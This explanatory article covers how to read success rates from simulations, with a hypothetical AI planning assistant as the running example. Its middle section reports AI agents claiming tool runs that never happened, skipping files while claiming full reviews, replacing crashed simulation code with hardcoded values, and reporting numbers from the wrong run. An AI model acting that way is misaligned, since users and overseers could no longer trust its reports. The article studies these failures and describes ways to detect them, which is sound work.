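# Interpreting Success Rates Reported from Simulated Scenarios

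## What a simulated success rate says

A simulated success rate is the fraction of runs of a computer simulation in which a plan passed some test of success. Engineers, financial planners and election forecasters use these rates, and an AI system that draws up plans can attach one to every proposal. The rate equals the chance that the plan will work only if several conditions hold, most of which concern matters outside the simulation.

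In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI planning assistant how to get goods from its depot to its shops by a deadline. The assistant proposes a plan and reports "87% success", meaning that the plan met the deadline in 870 of 1,000 simulated runs.

A scenario is one complete set of circumstances in which the plan might have to work, including the traffic, the weather, breakdowns and who turns up for the shift. The simulator is the program or AI model that works out what happens in a scenario. A run is one trial of the plan in one scenario with one random seed. The seed is the starting number from which the program derives its chance events, so the same seed reproduces the same run. The success criterion, here arrival by the deadline, determines whether each run counts as a success or a failure. The assistant's 1,000 runs break down as follows.

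| Kind of scenario | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 700 | 672 | 96% |
| Disrupted | 250 | 185 | 74% |
| Severe | 50 | 13 | 26% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 87% |

The 87% success rate is a weighted average over the kinds of day in the table, none of which has that rate itself. Somebody had to choose how likely each kind of day was to appear in the runs, here 70%, 25% and 5%. These probabilities are called the scenario distribution.

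### Counting successes in random trials

The estimate itself has a short definition. Draw n scenarios from the scenario distribution and run the plan once in each. Let I be 1 for a run that meets the success criterion and 0 for a run that fails. The simulated success rate is the average of these indicators:

simulated success rate = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n = 870 / 1,000 = 0.87

Engineers use the same formula to estimate the probability that something fails. OpenTURNS's *Monte Carlo simulation*, a page from the manual of a software library for uncertainty analysis, defines the estimate as the proportion of sampled cases in which the failure occurs. By the law of large numbers, that proportion approaches a fixed value as n grows. This value depends on the simulator and the scenario distribution, so ten million runs would estimate it very precisely but add no information about real roads.

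The procedure is called Monte Carlo simulation. Eckhardt (1987) reprints an account of its origin by Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. While recovering from an illness in 1946, Ulam tried to calculate the chance of winning a game of Canfield solitaire. After much combinatorial work, he wondered whether it might be more practical to play a hundred games and count the wins. John von Neumann saw that the new electronic computers could do the same for neutrons in a fission device. In his 1947 scheme, the computer follows one neutron at a time, using random digits to determine how far it travels and whether a collision ends in scattering, absorption or fission. He estimated that following 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each would take about five hours.

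Ulam's hundred games would have been real games. Shuffling the pack produces the distribution of scenarios and the rules determine every result, so the fraction of wins is already evidence about solitaire. The neutron calculation also needed data on the materials to set the probability of each event. Simulating a delivery plan requires still more, because somebody has to decide how often a severe day occurs, and a program has to stand in for drivers, roads and loading bays. Vose Software's *Monte Carlo Simulation*, a guide from a company that sells simulation tools, acknowledges that the modeller chooses the distributions and that the simulation leaves out risks nobody thought of.

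### Four meanings of "87% success"

Read most modestly, the sentence means only that 870 runs met the deadline and 130 did not. For this count to be true, the runs must have taken place and been tallied correctly. Nate Silver (2024), an American election forecaster, published a count of this kind on the day of the 2024 presidential election. Kamala Harris won 40,012 of his model's 80,000 simulated elections, Donald Trump won 39,718, and 270 ended in an Electoral College tie.

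Most people take the count as an estimate of the simulator's long-run rate, the fraction of runs that would succeed if the runs went on forever. This requires the runs to be independent draws from one scenario distribution, and the report to include all of them. Even then, the estimate carries sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from making a finite number of runs. If Harris had won twelve fewer of Silver's simulations, she would have won exactly half, and a fresh set of seeds could easily have changed the count by more than that.

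The company cares about something else, namely whether the plan would meet its deadline on about 87 of 100 real days. That is the real success rate: the fraction of real trials that would meet the same criterion under the conditions that actually occur. The simulated rate is a weighted sum,

0.70 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 0.26 = 0.87

and the real rate has the same form, with the true frequency of each kind of day in place of the assumed one and the plan's true success rate on such days in place of the simulated one. So the step from simulator to world needs both sets of numbers to be about right, unless their errors happen to cancel. It also needs the drivers to carry out the plan that the simulator tried. For one particular day there is a further condition, that nobody knows anything to set that day apart. If the dispatcher hears on Monday evening that the main bridge is shut, Tuesday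 is a disrupted day, and the figure to take from the same 1,000 runs is 74%.

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) warn against unknowingly treating frequencies in a simulation as probabilities in the real world. Model-land is their name for the world inside a simulation, where every quantity is well defined. They worry most about Big Surprises, important events that the model cannot produce. If the delivery simulator does not include strikes, no number of runs will produce one, and you could not tell from the results that strikes were left out.

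Their remedy depends on the task. In "weather-like" tasks, such as a daily delivery round, forecasters can repeatedly compare forecasts with outcomes and learn when the model goes wrong. In "climate-like" tasks, such as planning the evacuation of a particular city, there may be only one forecast and one outcome. Until that outcome is known, people have to rely on expert judgement of the model when applying its results to the real world.

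Someone may also use "87%" for a degree of confidence, meaning how sure a person should be, all things considered, that the plan will meet its deadline. Here the chance that the whole calculation is wrong comes in. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only on condition that the argument behind it is sound. With X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

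P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the simulator and its scenario distribution are good enough, and would give the plan a 50% chance of success if they are not. Her confidence in the plan should then be 0.87 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20, or about 80%. For her confidence to match the simulated 87%, she would have to be practically certain that the simulation is good enough, or expect an 87% chance of success even if the simulation were not good enough.

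How much the correction matters depends on the reported figure and on how much doubt there is about its source. In an example from Ord and colleagues, who were writing about catastrophes, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. A one-in-a-thousand doubt would barely change a success rate of 87%, but a 20% doubt changes it noticeably and lowers near-perfect scores the most. If all 1,000 runs had succeeded, the same manager's confidence would be 90%, with the 10-point shortfall due entirely to doubt about the simulation.

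A flawed simulator could just as well have made the plan look worse than it is. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, considered this objection using an imaginary election model. He argued that a model moves a person away from their starting belief, and that doubt about the model should move them part of the way back. For an election between two candidates, he put the starting belief at 50%. For the delivery company, it would come from the record of similar plans. If those met their deadlines 95% of the time, doubt about the simulator should raise the manager's confidence a little above 87%.

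### Where the number came from

An assistant can report a success rate in the same words after doing quite different work. It may have run an external simulator, such as a traffic model, or a short program it wrote for the task. In either case, the runs took place on a computer. An outsider with the code and records can look up the assumed share of severe days, repeat a run from its seed and recount the successes. The definition of the estimate then applies without changes.

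An AI model may instead have acted as the simulator. A model that predicts what follows from an action is called a world model, and a language model can serve as one if it is given a description of the day and the plan and writes what happens next. The runs can still be counted, but the rules that connect snow with late lorries are now in the model's learned parameters, where an outsider cannot simply read them. An outsider cannot simply read the scenario distribution either, unless somebody drew the scenarios from a written list. A thousand runs may all rest on the same wrong assumption about how long unloading takes. If the model also judges which runs succeeded, the success criterion becomes hard to inspect too.

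Finally, a language model can write "870 of 1,000 simulations succeeded" without having run any simulations. In that case the count is false, there is no long-run rate to estimate, and any margin of error calculated from "1,000 runs" is meaningless. The 87% is only a probability judgement. It could be a good one, but the only evidence for that would be calibration, which is how closely probabilities stated in the past matched how often the events then occurred.

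### How readers misread probabilities

Even a sound figure can mislead readers, and the best evidence of this comes from election forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw the favoured candidate's projected vote share, some saw the probability of winning, and some saw both. The researchers set the vote share at random between 45% and 55% and calculated the matching probabilities, which ran from 13% to 87%. A projected share of 55% and an 87% chance of winning therefore expressed the same forecast.

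Readers interpreted the two figures differently. Those who saw "87%" expected the candidate to take 64.6% of the vote on average, a landslide, while those who saw "55%" expected 56.5%. When asked how likely the candidate was to win, the first group answered 69.9% on average, although they had just read 87%, and the second group answered 59.6%. Some readers confused the vote share with the chance of winning. Among those shown only the probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, and 38% of the whole sample gave the same number for both.

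Silver objected that the experiment found people underconfident, the reverse of what would support the study's claim that forecasts keep voters at home. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and replied that he saw no evidence of underconfidence in the paper. The drop from 87% to 69.9% is such evidence, so Silver was right on that measure. Readers still misread the forecast, though, since they lowered the chance and overestimated the margin at the same time. Lowering the chance was not necessarily a mistake. As Westwood and colleagues noted, forecasters tend to underestimate their own errors, and a reader who knew this would also move towards 50%. The effect on turnout remains unsettled, but the misreading of margins has also been found elsewhere.

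*High Chances and Close Margins* (Urminsky, Shen and Nero, 2018) found that people who are told the probability of an outcome overestimate the margin, in studies using real election forecasts, basketball games and a jar of 99 red and green marbles. The jar study matters most because the researchers could calculate the right answer exactly and paid people for accuracy. People who were told the probability that most of the marbles were red still overestimated how many more red marbles than green there were. *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* (Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,934 people shortly before the 2022 French presidential election. Some saw no forecast, and the others saw a real one in one or more formats. Seeing only probabilities made people's expectations of the vote shares less accurate, while seeing probabilities with projected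 vote shares made people better at naming the two candidates who would reach the second round.

None of these experiments involved a delivery plan, so it is a guess that readers would make similar mistakes with one. They might take "87% success" to mean that 87% of the goods arrive on time, or that the plan usually has hours to spare. But if arrival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a plan that arrives on average only 23 minutes early meets its deadline about 87% of the time. The French result suggests that printing the typical margin next to the success rate would be an easy remedy.

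### The checks, in order

The first check on a reported success rate is whether anyone ran the simulation. Starting there saves work, because without runs there is no sampling error to calculate and no simulator to compare with reality.

1. Did the runs take place, and do the records yield the reported count?
2. What counted as success, and would the people who depend on the plan accept that criterion?
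3. How many runs were there, and how much sampling error does that number leave?
4. Which scenarios went into the runs, in what proportions, and on whose assumption?
5. How large is the simulator gap, the difference between simulated and real success rates on matched scenarios?
6. Did the planner pick this plan because it scored best in the same simulator?
7. How have earlier probabilities from the same source compared with what happened?

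## Checking that the simulations were run

In ordinary simulation software, the same loop performs the runs and counts the successes, so the software is very unlikely to report 870 successes unless the runs took place. A language model writes its report separately from any work it has done, and may write the same report whether a program completed 1,000 runs, completed 200, crashed on the first or never started.

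### Reports of work that never happened

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the AI research laboratory Transluce in April 2025, describes a well-known early case. A pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, claimed to have run code in conversations where it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI attributed such claims to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to correct this, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure.

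The software around a model is sometimes part of the reason it reports results from a tool that never ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined records of 13 mostly older models answering questions with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of the records reported a tool's results although no tool had run. The program that passed requests to the tools stopped as soon as it found a final answer in the model's text, so when a model wrote its request and answer together, the program never carried out the request and the answer contained an invented result.

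Plausible results from agents that ran no tool are hard to spot by reading. Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's records, and the majority accepted such a result in eight of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under a rule that compared answers with short reference texts, but 5.6% on the same records under a check of the tool calls and the values they returned.

Smyth and colleagues compared how truthfully 2026 models report how much of their work they did. They gave 12 models folders of files to review, for tasks such as a security audit of a billing service, and recorded every tool call. They counted a file as read if the model received even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs, the final report misled the reader by claiming a full review or not mentioning the skipped files.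 The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Report claimed a full review | Report left the gap out | Report disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
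| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs.

The three GPT-5.6 models in the study, which OpenAI released after its remedy for o3, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The remedy may still have worked against the original fault, since skipping a file is different from inventing a program run. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thoroughness, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. But running a thousand simulations is a long, repetitive job, and an assistant could run 200 and report 1,000. Sharing the job among several agents does not solve this problem. When six of the models had to delegate, they covered more files overall, but 83–100% of the reports that were still incomplete did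 not disclose the gap.

### When the simulation code fails

Invented results often follow a failure in the real work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent whose download tool is unavailable. The agent makes up the file's contents, saves them and reports success, so a user who looks for the file will find one.

Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in simulation work. Their benchmark, *PRBench*, asks agents to reproduce the computed results of 30 published physics papers by writing the code from scratch. In several tasks, the agents arrived at invented data in three stages:

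1. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, which then crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly.
2. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent filled the output files by other means, such as simplified formulas, curves fitted by hand or hardcoded values, which are numbers typed directly into the program.
3. The files had the required format, so the invention was hard to detect from the files alone.

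In one task, the agent had to simulate a chain of quantum particles with a method that first builds up a rough solution and then sweeps back and forth along the chain to improve it. The code's sweep stage only repeated the build-up. The plotting scripts calculated their curves from exponential-decay formulas with hardcoded constants instead of using the simulation's output. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

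Qiu and colleagues say only that this failure occurred in "several tasks", so its frequency is unknown. It occurred even though the instructions forbade hardcoded outputs, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from early instructions over a long job. The agents, which used models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and Kimi K2.5, were also far from able to do the work properly. The best scored 34% on average, and none fully reproduced any paper's results. Models that can get the simulation working have less reason to fake it, so later models may do so less often.

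The same could happen with a delivery simulator. If it crashes whenever a bridge is shut, the agent might replace it with a line of code that records a success with probability 0.87. The log would then have 1,000 entries and about 870 successes, even though no deliveries had been simulated.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

A claim can be false even when its number is genuine, because the number came from a different run. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in scientific papers by AI agents in *Beyond fabrication*. In the benchmark they studied, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent papers and handed in their working files. A language model, GPT-6-Astra, judged each of the 135 submissions four times. Of the 540 judgments, 450 ended in a failure of research integrity, and only 21 submissions passed the integrity stage.

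Most failures were mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent had done. One paper reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine, and another reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The judge found that code and paper disagreed in 52% of the assessments that checked for this, but it found hardcoded values in only 1%. These results may differ from PRBench's because these agents chose their own research questions and did not have to produce a prescribed set of figures.

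To find out where unsupported numbers came from, the researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files, 47 matched a value from a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the files. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers were real values reported in the wrong place. The sample included extra claims of the kind that is easiest to verify, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The other six numbers may not have been invented either, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

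The errors resemble ordinary record-keeping mistakes. One paper gave a single seed's result as the average over three seeds. Another reported the baseline's score as the proposed method's. A third number matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. Two of the researchers independently labelled 48 claims and agreed on 94% of them, so the categories are reasonably clear, although the sample is small and comes from one benchmark.

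Searching the files for the reported number does not catch such errors. In this sample, a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the two numbers. With C for the words around the claim and E for the words that label a matching value in the files, it calculates

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two have in common and |C ∪ E| the number of different words in both together. Shared words raise the score, and long, general labels lower it. The checker then repeats the search with ten false values close to the reported one; for 0.4583 they lie between 0.4573 and 0.4593. It certifies the claim only if the score is at least 0.12 and no false value scores as well.

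The checker certified 85 of the 211 claims, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable to the right result. On submissions set aside for a final test, it was right about 27 of 29. But after the same correction for the sampling, it certifies only about 23% of claims. Human labellers could trace 57% of the claims it left uncertified in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample, so a failure to certify is poor evidence that a number is false. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that saw the same evidence, recognised nearly all the traceable claims but also accepted 19 of the 47 claims from the wrong source.

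Across 99 submissions, the checker certified on average 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's astra-6 and 63% from its sol-5.6, against 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. The benchmark's judge also passed those two most often. The judge is an OpenAI model and could be biased toward OpenAI's agents, but the checker, which uses no language model, produced a similar result.

Finding "87%" in a log shows only that some run produced that figure. A planning assistant that tries many drafts logs many success rates, and two drafts can easily have the same two-digit percentage. This kind of checker also couldn't establish that the delivery plan's simulations were run, because it ignores whole numbers. It would test "87%" but skip "870" and "1,000".

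### Language models as random samplers

An assistant without a tool for running code might still have simulated the 1,000 days as it wrote, choosing each day's weather and outcome. But it would have had to produce random draws with the right frequencies, which language models do badly.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 draws from each of 15 probability distributions. Each model produced the draws both as a batch in one reply and through 1,000 independent requests for a single draw. A set of draws passed if a statistical test found no clear departure from the target distribution. A working random-number generator passes such a test about 99 times in 100. In batches, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions (7%) and the best passed six (40%). With independent requests, ten models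 passed none and the eleventh passed one.

One of the 15 distributions was a weighted coin that should come up 1 in 70% of draws. With independent requests, eight of the 11 models missed that share by 27 to 32 percentage points, about as much as a model that always answers 1 would. Yang and Zhang (2025) had found the same pattern in *Failure to Mix*. When they asked for a 1 with a probability of 49%, models answered 0 nearly every time, and above 50% they switched to 1. Raising the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words) to its maximum made essentially no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Working out the right probability didn't help either. In a problem about assigning a fragment of genetic code to one of two genes, five models correctly worked out that they should choose the first gene 40% of the time, and then almost never chose it.

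This habit would inflate the delivery plan's success rate. If the model always chose the likeliest kind of day, all 1,000 days would be calm and the success rate would be 96%. If it got the mix of days right but always chose the likelier outcome, the plan would succeed on every calm or disrupted day and fail on every severe one, and the rate would be 95%. With both errors, the rate would be 100%. A real model would probably be less consistent, since Yang and Zhang's models behaved more erratically when they had three options.

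When a model writes all the draws in one reply, it can look back and adjust the proportions, but the results then vary too little between replies. Yang and Zhang asked for ten draws per reply, each with a 15% chance of being a 1. Ten independent draws contain exactly one 1 about 35% of the time, and three or more about 18% of the time. For most models, the number of 1s per reply clustered heavily at exactly one. Repeated batches like this would agree more closely than real simulations do, making the rate look more certain than it is.

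Zhao and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when six models wrote descriptions of people. The heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the actual standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm. A model that makes up delivery days may likewise leave out the extreme ones. Longer batches do not fix this. For the two models tested with up to 2,000 draws, the error in batches grew after about 1,000 draws, whereas a proper sampler's error shrinks with more draws.

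Running code avoids the problem. Yang and Zhang report that models such as GPT-5 produced the target frequencies when asked to generate the draws with a program. If a language model has to serve as the simulator, a random-number generator can choose the scenarios beforehand. If no code is available, it is probably better to ask the model for a probability than for a tally of imagined runs, because the models in the gene problem got the probability right but the draws wrong.

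### Rerunning and recounting

When an assistant says that it ran a program, someone can check the claim in four steps.

1. Obtain the code, the seeds, the scenario list and the log. The log should have a line for every run, with its scenario, seed, arrival time and version of the plan. It should come from the software that executed the program, because an agent can write a log file as easily as a report. This step exposes the plainest fabrications, where no program exists. It does not prove fabrication if records are missing, since the assistant may have failed to save them, and it can miss a careful fake. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident investigated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

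2. Rerun the program in an empty folder. With the same seeds, a deterministic simulator should give exactly 870 successes again. Gurram replayed 10,396 logged tool results in this way and reproduced every one. If the simulator is a language model, or if runs share data that change along the way, only a rough match is possible. Two honest batches of 1,000 runs would differ by less than about three percentage points 19 times in 20. A rerun detects invented counts and code that never worked, but a program with a hardcoded answer will repeat that answer faithfully. To catch this, change an input, for instance by making every day severe. If the rate stays at 87%, the program is not simulating the days. A rerun also repeats honest mistakes. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe an agent whose analysis of river basins ran without error and came within a few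 per cent of the right values, although the agent had left out a necessary weighting. In the same way, an assistant that made equal numbers of calm, disrupted and severe runs and forgot to weight them would report 65% every time. Somebody has to read the code to find such a mistake.

3. Recount the successes from the individual lines of the log, and compare the scenarios there with the scenario list. The recount finds wrong totals and runs that dropped out. If the program started 1,040 runs and 40 crashed, 870 successes are only 84% of the runs started. The comparison finds substitutions. One of the agents that Kuznetsov and colleagues audited lost access to a climate-model configuration and used another in its place. It recorded the change correctly, but the set of simulations no longer meant the same thing. Neither check will reveal that the assistant made several genuine batches and reported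 only the best, if the log covers just that one.

4. Match the claim to its run. The plan, the deadline and the scenario list behind the 870 successes should be the ones in the report. Suppose they belong to an earlier draft in which the lorries left at five in the morning, while the proposed plan has them leave at six. The first three steps could all go smoothly, and only this one would expose the error. It cannot show whether the simulated roads resemble real ones. If no match turns up, the next move is to ask for the missing records or make the runs afresh, because most of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could not certify were traceable after all.

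## Deciding what counts as success and how many runs are enough

A confirmed count of 870 successes is still only a count of the runs that met the success criterion. For the delivery plan, the success rate depends heavily on the deadline. If the lorries again arrive 23 minutes early on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, setting the deadline ten minutes earlier cuts the rate from 87% to 74%, and setting it ten minutes later raises it to 95%, with no change to the plan or the roads.

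Success rates in robot tests also depend on what counts as success. Many tests count a hold on any part of an object, with reported success rates above 95%. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies (rules or trained systems that choose actions as a situation unfolds) and required each to grasp a particular part, such as the cap of a bottle. The best policy succeeded 80% of the time. Part of the drop may come from differences in the tasks, but anyone who needs the bottle held by its cap should ask for the stricter figure.

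### The moment of measurement

A success criterion also has to specify when to check the outcome. *SimuHome* (2025), a simulated home in which language models control the lights and appliances, checks immediately after the model's last command. It reports that GPT-4.1 satisfied 44% of the requests in which users hinted at what they wanted, for instance by complaining about a dark room. The model had often told the lights to fade over two or three seconds, so they were still changing at the time of the check. Waiting three seconds before checking raised its success rate to 62%. *SimuHome* checks immediately because nobody had asked for a gradual change and because something else in the home could disturb a later reading.

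*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same simulator's light scenarios on real lamps in a home. All 240 trials had passed in the simulator. The study then applied four criteria to the same 240 physical trials, at delays as short as a twentieth of a second after the command.

| Criterion | Failures in 240 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The command was complete at the first check | 240 | 0% |
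| The software reported the right state | 20 | 92% |
| A camera saw the right state | 42 | 82.5% |
| The light settled in the right state | 0 | 100% |

In all 42 failures on camera, a light was still visibly on a quarter of a second or less after the command to turn it off. For a bedroom lamp, only the settled state is likely to matter. The early readings matter if an agent uses them to choose its next action, because it would be acting on a room that has not changed yet. The failure counts also depend on that home's equipment. In 200 trials at an office and a second home, no trial failed the first, second or fourth criterion, because the software there waits for the device to confirm a change before reporting it.

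Delivery deadlines have the same ambiguity. If a lorry passes the shop's gate at 8:55 and the goods reach the shelves at 9:40, whether the delivery met a nine o'clock deadline depends on which event the deadline refers to.

### Runs without a result

Some runs crash or end in a state that nobody can judge, and the success rate depends on whether the denominator includes them. In the earlier example of 40 crashes among 1,040 delivery runs, counting every crash as a failure gave 84%. If all 40 had succeeded, the rate would have been 87.5%. The true rate for the whole batch lies between these two figures, which differ by the share of runs with no result.

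The share of runs left unscored varies widely. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its supplementary experiments, so the rule for counting unscored runs could change the overall rate by only about half a percentage point. An analysis in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) left out about 27% of trials because the testing equipment had failed. If a delivery simulator lost 27% of its runs and 87% of the rest succeeded, the success rate for all runs could be anywhere from 64% to 91%.

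Leaving out a run is fair when the cause has nothing to do with the plan, such as a power cut. It makes the plan look better than it is when the simulator tends to crash on difficult days. Zhan and colleagues saw this effect when they added a second simulator, which could not evaluate the shortest delay. The camera showed failures in 30 of the 160 trials that the first simulator passed (18.75%) and in 21 of the 120 that both passed (17.5%). The second simulator caught none of the failures that the first one missed, and the failure rate fell because 40 hard trials had dropped out.

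*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain computer systems, has a sensible rule for which runs to count. Testers repeat a run if the setup fails before the agent starts. After that everything counts, including damage the agent does to its own environment, and a run scores zero if the agent leaves the environment too broken to check. Timeouts need more care, since *Benchmarks as Software* found that 11.8% of the agents that ran out of time had completed the task. Where the right rule is debatable, the simplest remedy is to calculate the rate under each rule. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) did this for runs spoiled by a simulated user's errors, and no agent's rate changed by more than 0.8 points.

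### How bad the failures are

A yes-or-no criterion does not record how large each failure is. For example, two delivery plans might each succeed in 87% of runs, but the goods arrive ten minutes late when the first plan fails and a day late when the second fails. Averaged over all runs, deliveries are 1.3 minutes late under the first plan and more than three hours late under the second.

Income Lab, which sells retirement-planning software, makes the same complaint about simulations of household savings. A simulated retirement counts as a success whether it ends with $1 or $4 million left, and as a failure whether the money runs out at 78 or at 94. The company sells an alternative to such scores, but its point follows from the definition of success.

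The score also doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. When Xu and colleagues tested robots on putting a peg in a hole, none of the five policies that followed language instructions succeeded in more than 3% of trials. One grasped the peg in 47% of trials and lined it up with the hole in 19%, while another grasped it in 39% but never lined it up, so an engineer would fix the two policies differently.

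For the delivery plan, it would help to print the 87% success rate beside the typical lateness of the 130 failed runs and the lateness that only the worst few runs exceed. Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?* explains that the last figure needs more runs to stabilize because few runs fall in the extremes.

### Fixed plans and revised plans

The retirement case raises another difficulty. Income Lab describes a couple with savings of $1.1 million who plan to spend $8,600 a month. In 850 of 1,000 simulated futures, they still have money at 95. The simulation assumes they always keep to the same spending, adjusted only for inflation, however badly the markets do, although most real couples would cut back.

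A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that markets do well for the first ten years in 80% of futures, after which the savings last in 95% of cases. In the other 20% of futures the first ten years go badly, and the savings then last in only 45% of cases. The fixed plan succeeds in

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 85%

of futures. Now let the couple respond to a bad decade by cutting their spending until their chance is back to 85%. The rate becomes

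0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 93%

Both figures are correct. The 85% describes a fixed plan and the 93% describes a policy of adjusting it, so a couple who intend to adjust should not use the first to judge their risk of running out of money. But they gain the extra eight points by living on less in one out of five simulated futures, and a criterion based only on whether the money lasted doesn't count those cuts. They could push the rate close to 100% by agreeing to cut their spending to almost nothing. A success rate for a revisable plan therefore needs a second figure for how often the revisions happen and how severe they are.

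In the delivery example, a dispatcher might revise the plan by rerouting lorries during the day. If rerouting rescued 40 of the 65 disrupted runs that failed, the plan would succeed in 91% of runs. For that figure to be realistic, the simulated dispatcher must know only what a real one would know at the time. If the simulated dispatcher learns of a bridge closure before it happens, the success rate will be higher than any real dispatcher could achieve. The company also has to let its dispatcher reroute lorries. If the drivers follow a printed route whatever happens, the rate to use is still 87%.

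### The margin of error on 870 out of 1,000

Once the criterion is settled, the number of runs determines the sampling error. Each run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p and, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of its square is also p. Its variance is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, so the total number of successes in n runs has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

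standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) = 0.0106

or 1.06 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the simulator's long-run rate, which gives a margin of about 2.1 points either way.

Simply adding and subtracting that margin works badly for small samples and extreme rates. If all of 50 runs succeeded, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if 50 runs had removed all doubt. The Wilson interval, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its statistics handbook, avoids this. It includes every long-run rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that goes with that long-run rate. With r for the observed rate and z = 1.96, its limits are

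(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 870 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval is 84.8% to 88.9%. For the 13 successes in 50 severe runs, it is 15.9% to 39.6%. The batch therefore gives a fairly precise estimate of the overall rate, but the plan could survive anywhere from about one in six severe days to two in five.

How many runs are enough depends on the precision somebody needs. For a margin of d either way, the number is roughly

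n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

At a success rate near 87%, a margin of error of five percentage points takes about 175 runs, and a margin of one point takes about 4,350. Estimating the success rate on severe days to within three points would take about 820 severe runs. If only 5% of runs are severe, getting that many would take about 16,400 runs in total, so simulating extra severe days separately takes fewer runs.

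More runs reduce only sampling error. They don't correct a badly chosen criterion, a wrong mix of scenarios or the gap between the simulator and the real world. In Zhan and colleagues' simulator, all 240 trials passed, and another 10,000 passes would not have revealed the 42 failures on camera.

### When no run fails

A batch of runs with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If each run fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is even lower for larger values of q, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and 50 severe runs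 without one are compatible with a rate of up to 6%.

Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects. With the lamps, for example, a check of the settled state found no failures in 240 trials, so the rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.25%. That limit applies only to settled failures, not to the brief ones, which took a camera to find.

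### Repeated seeds are not new scenarios

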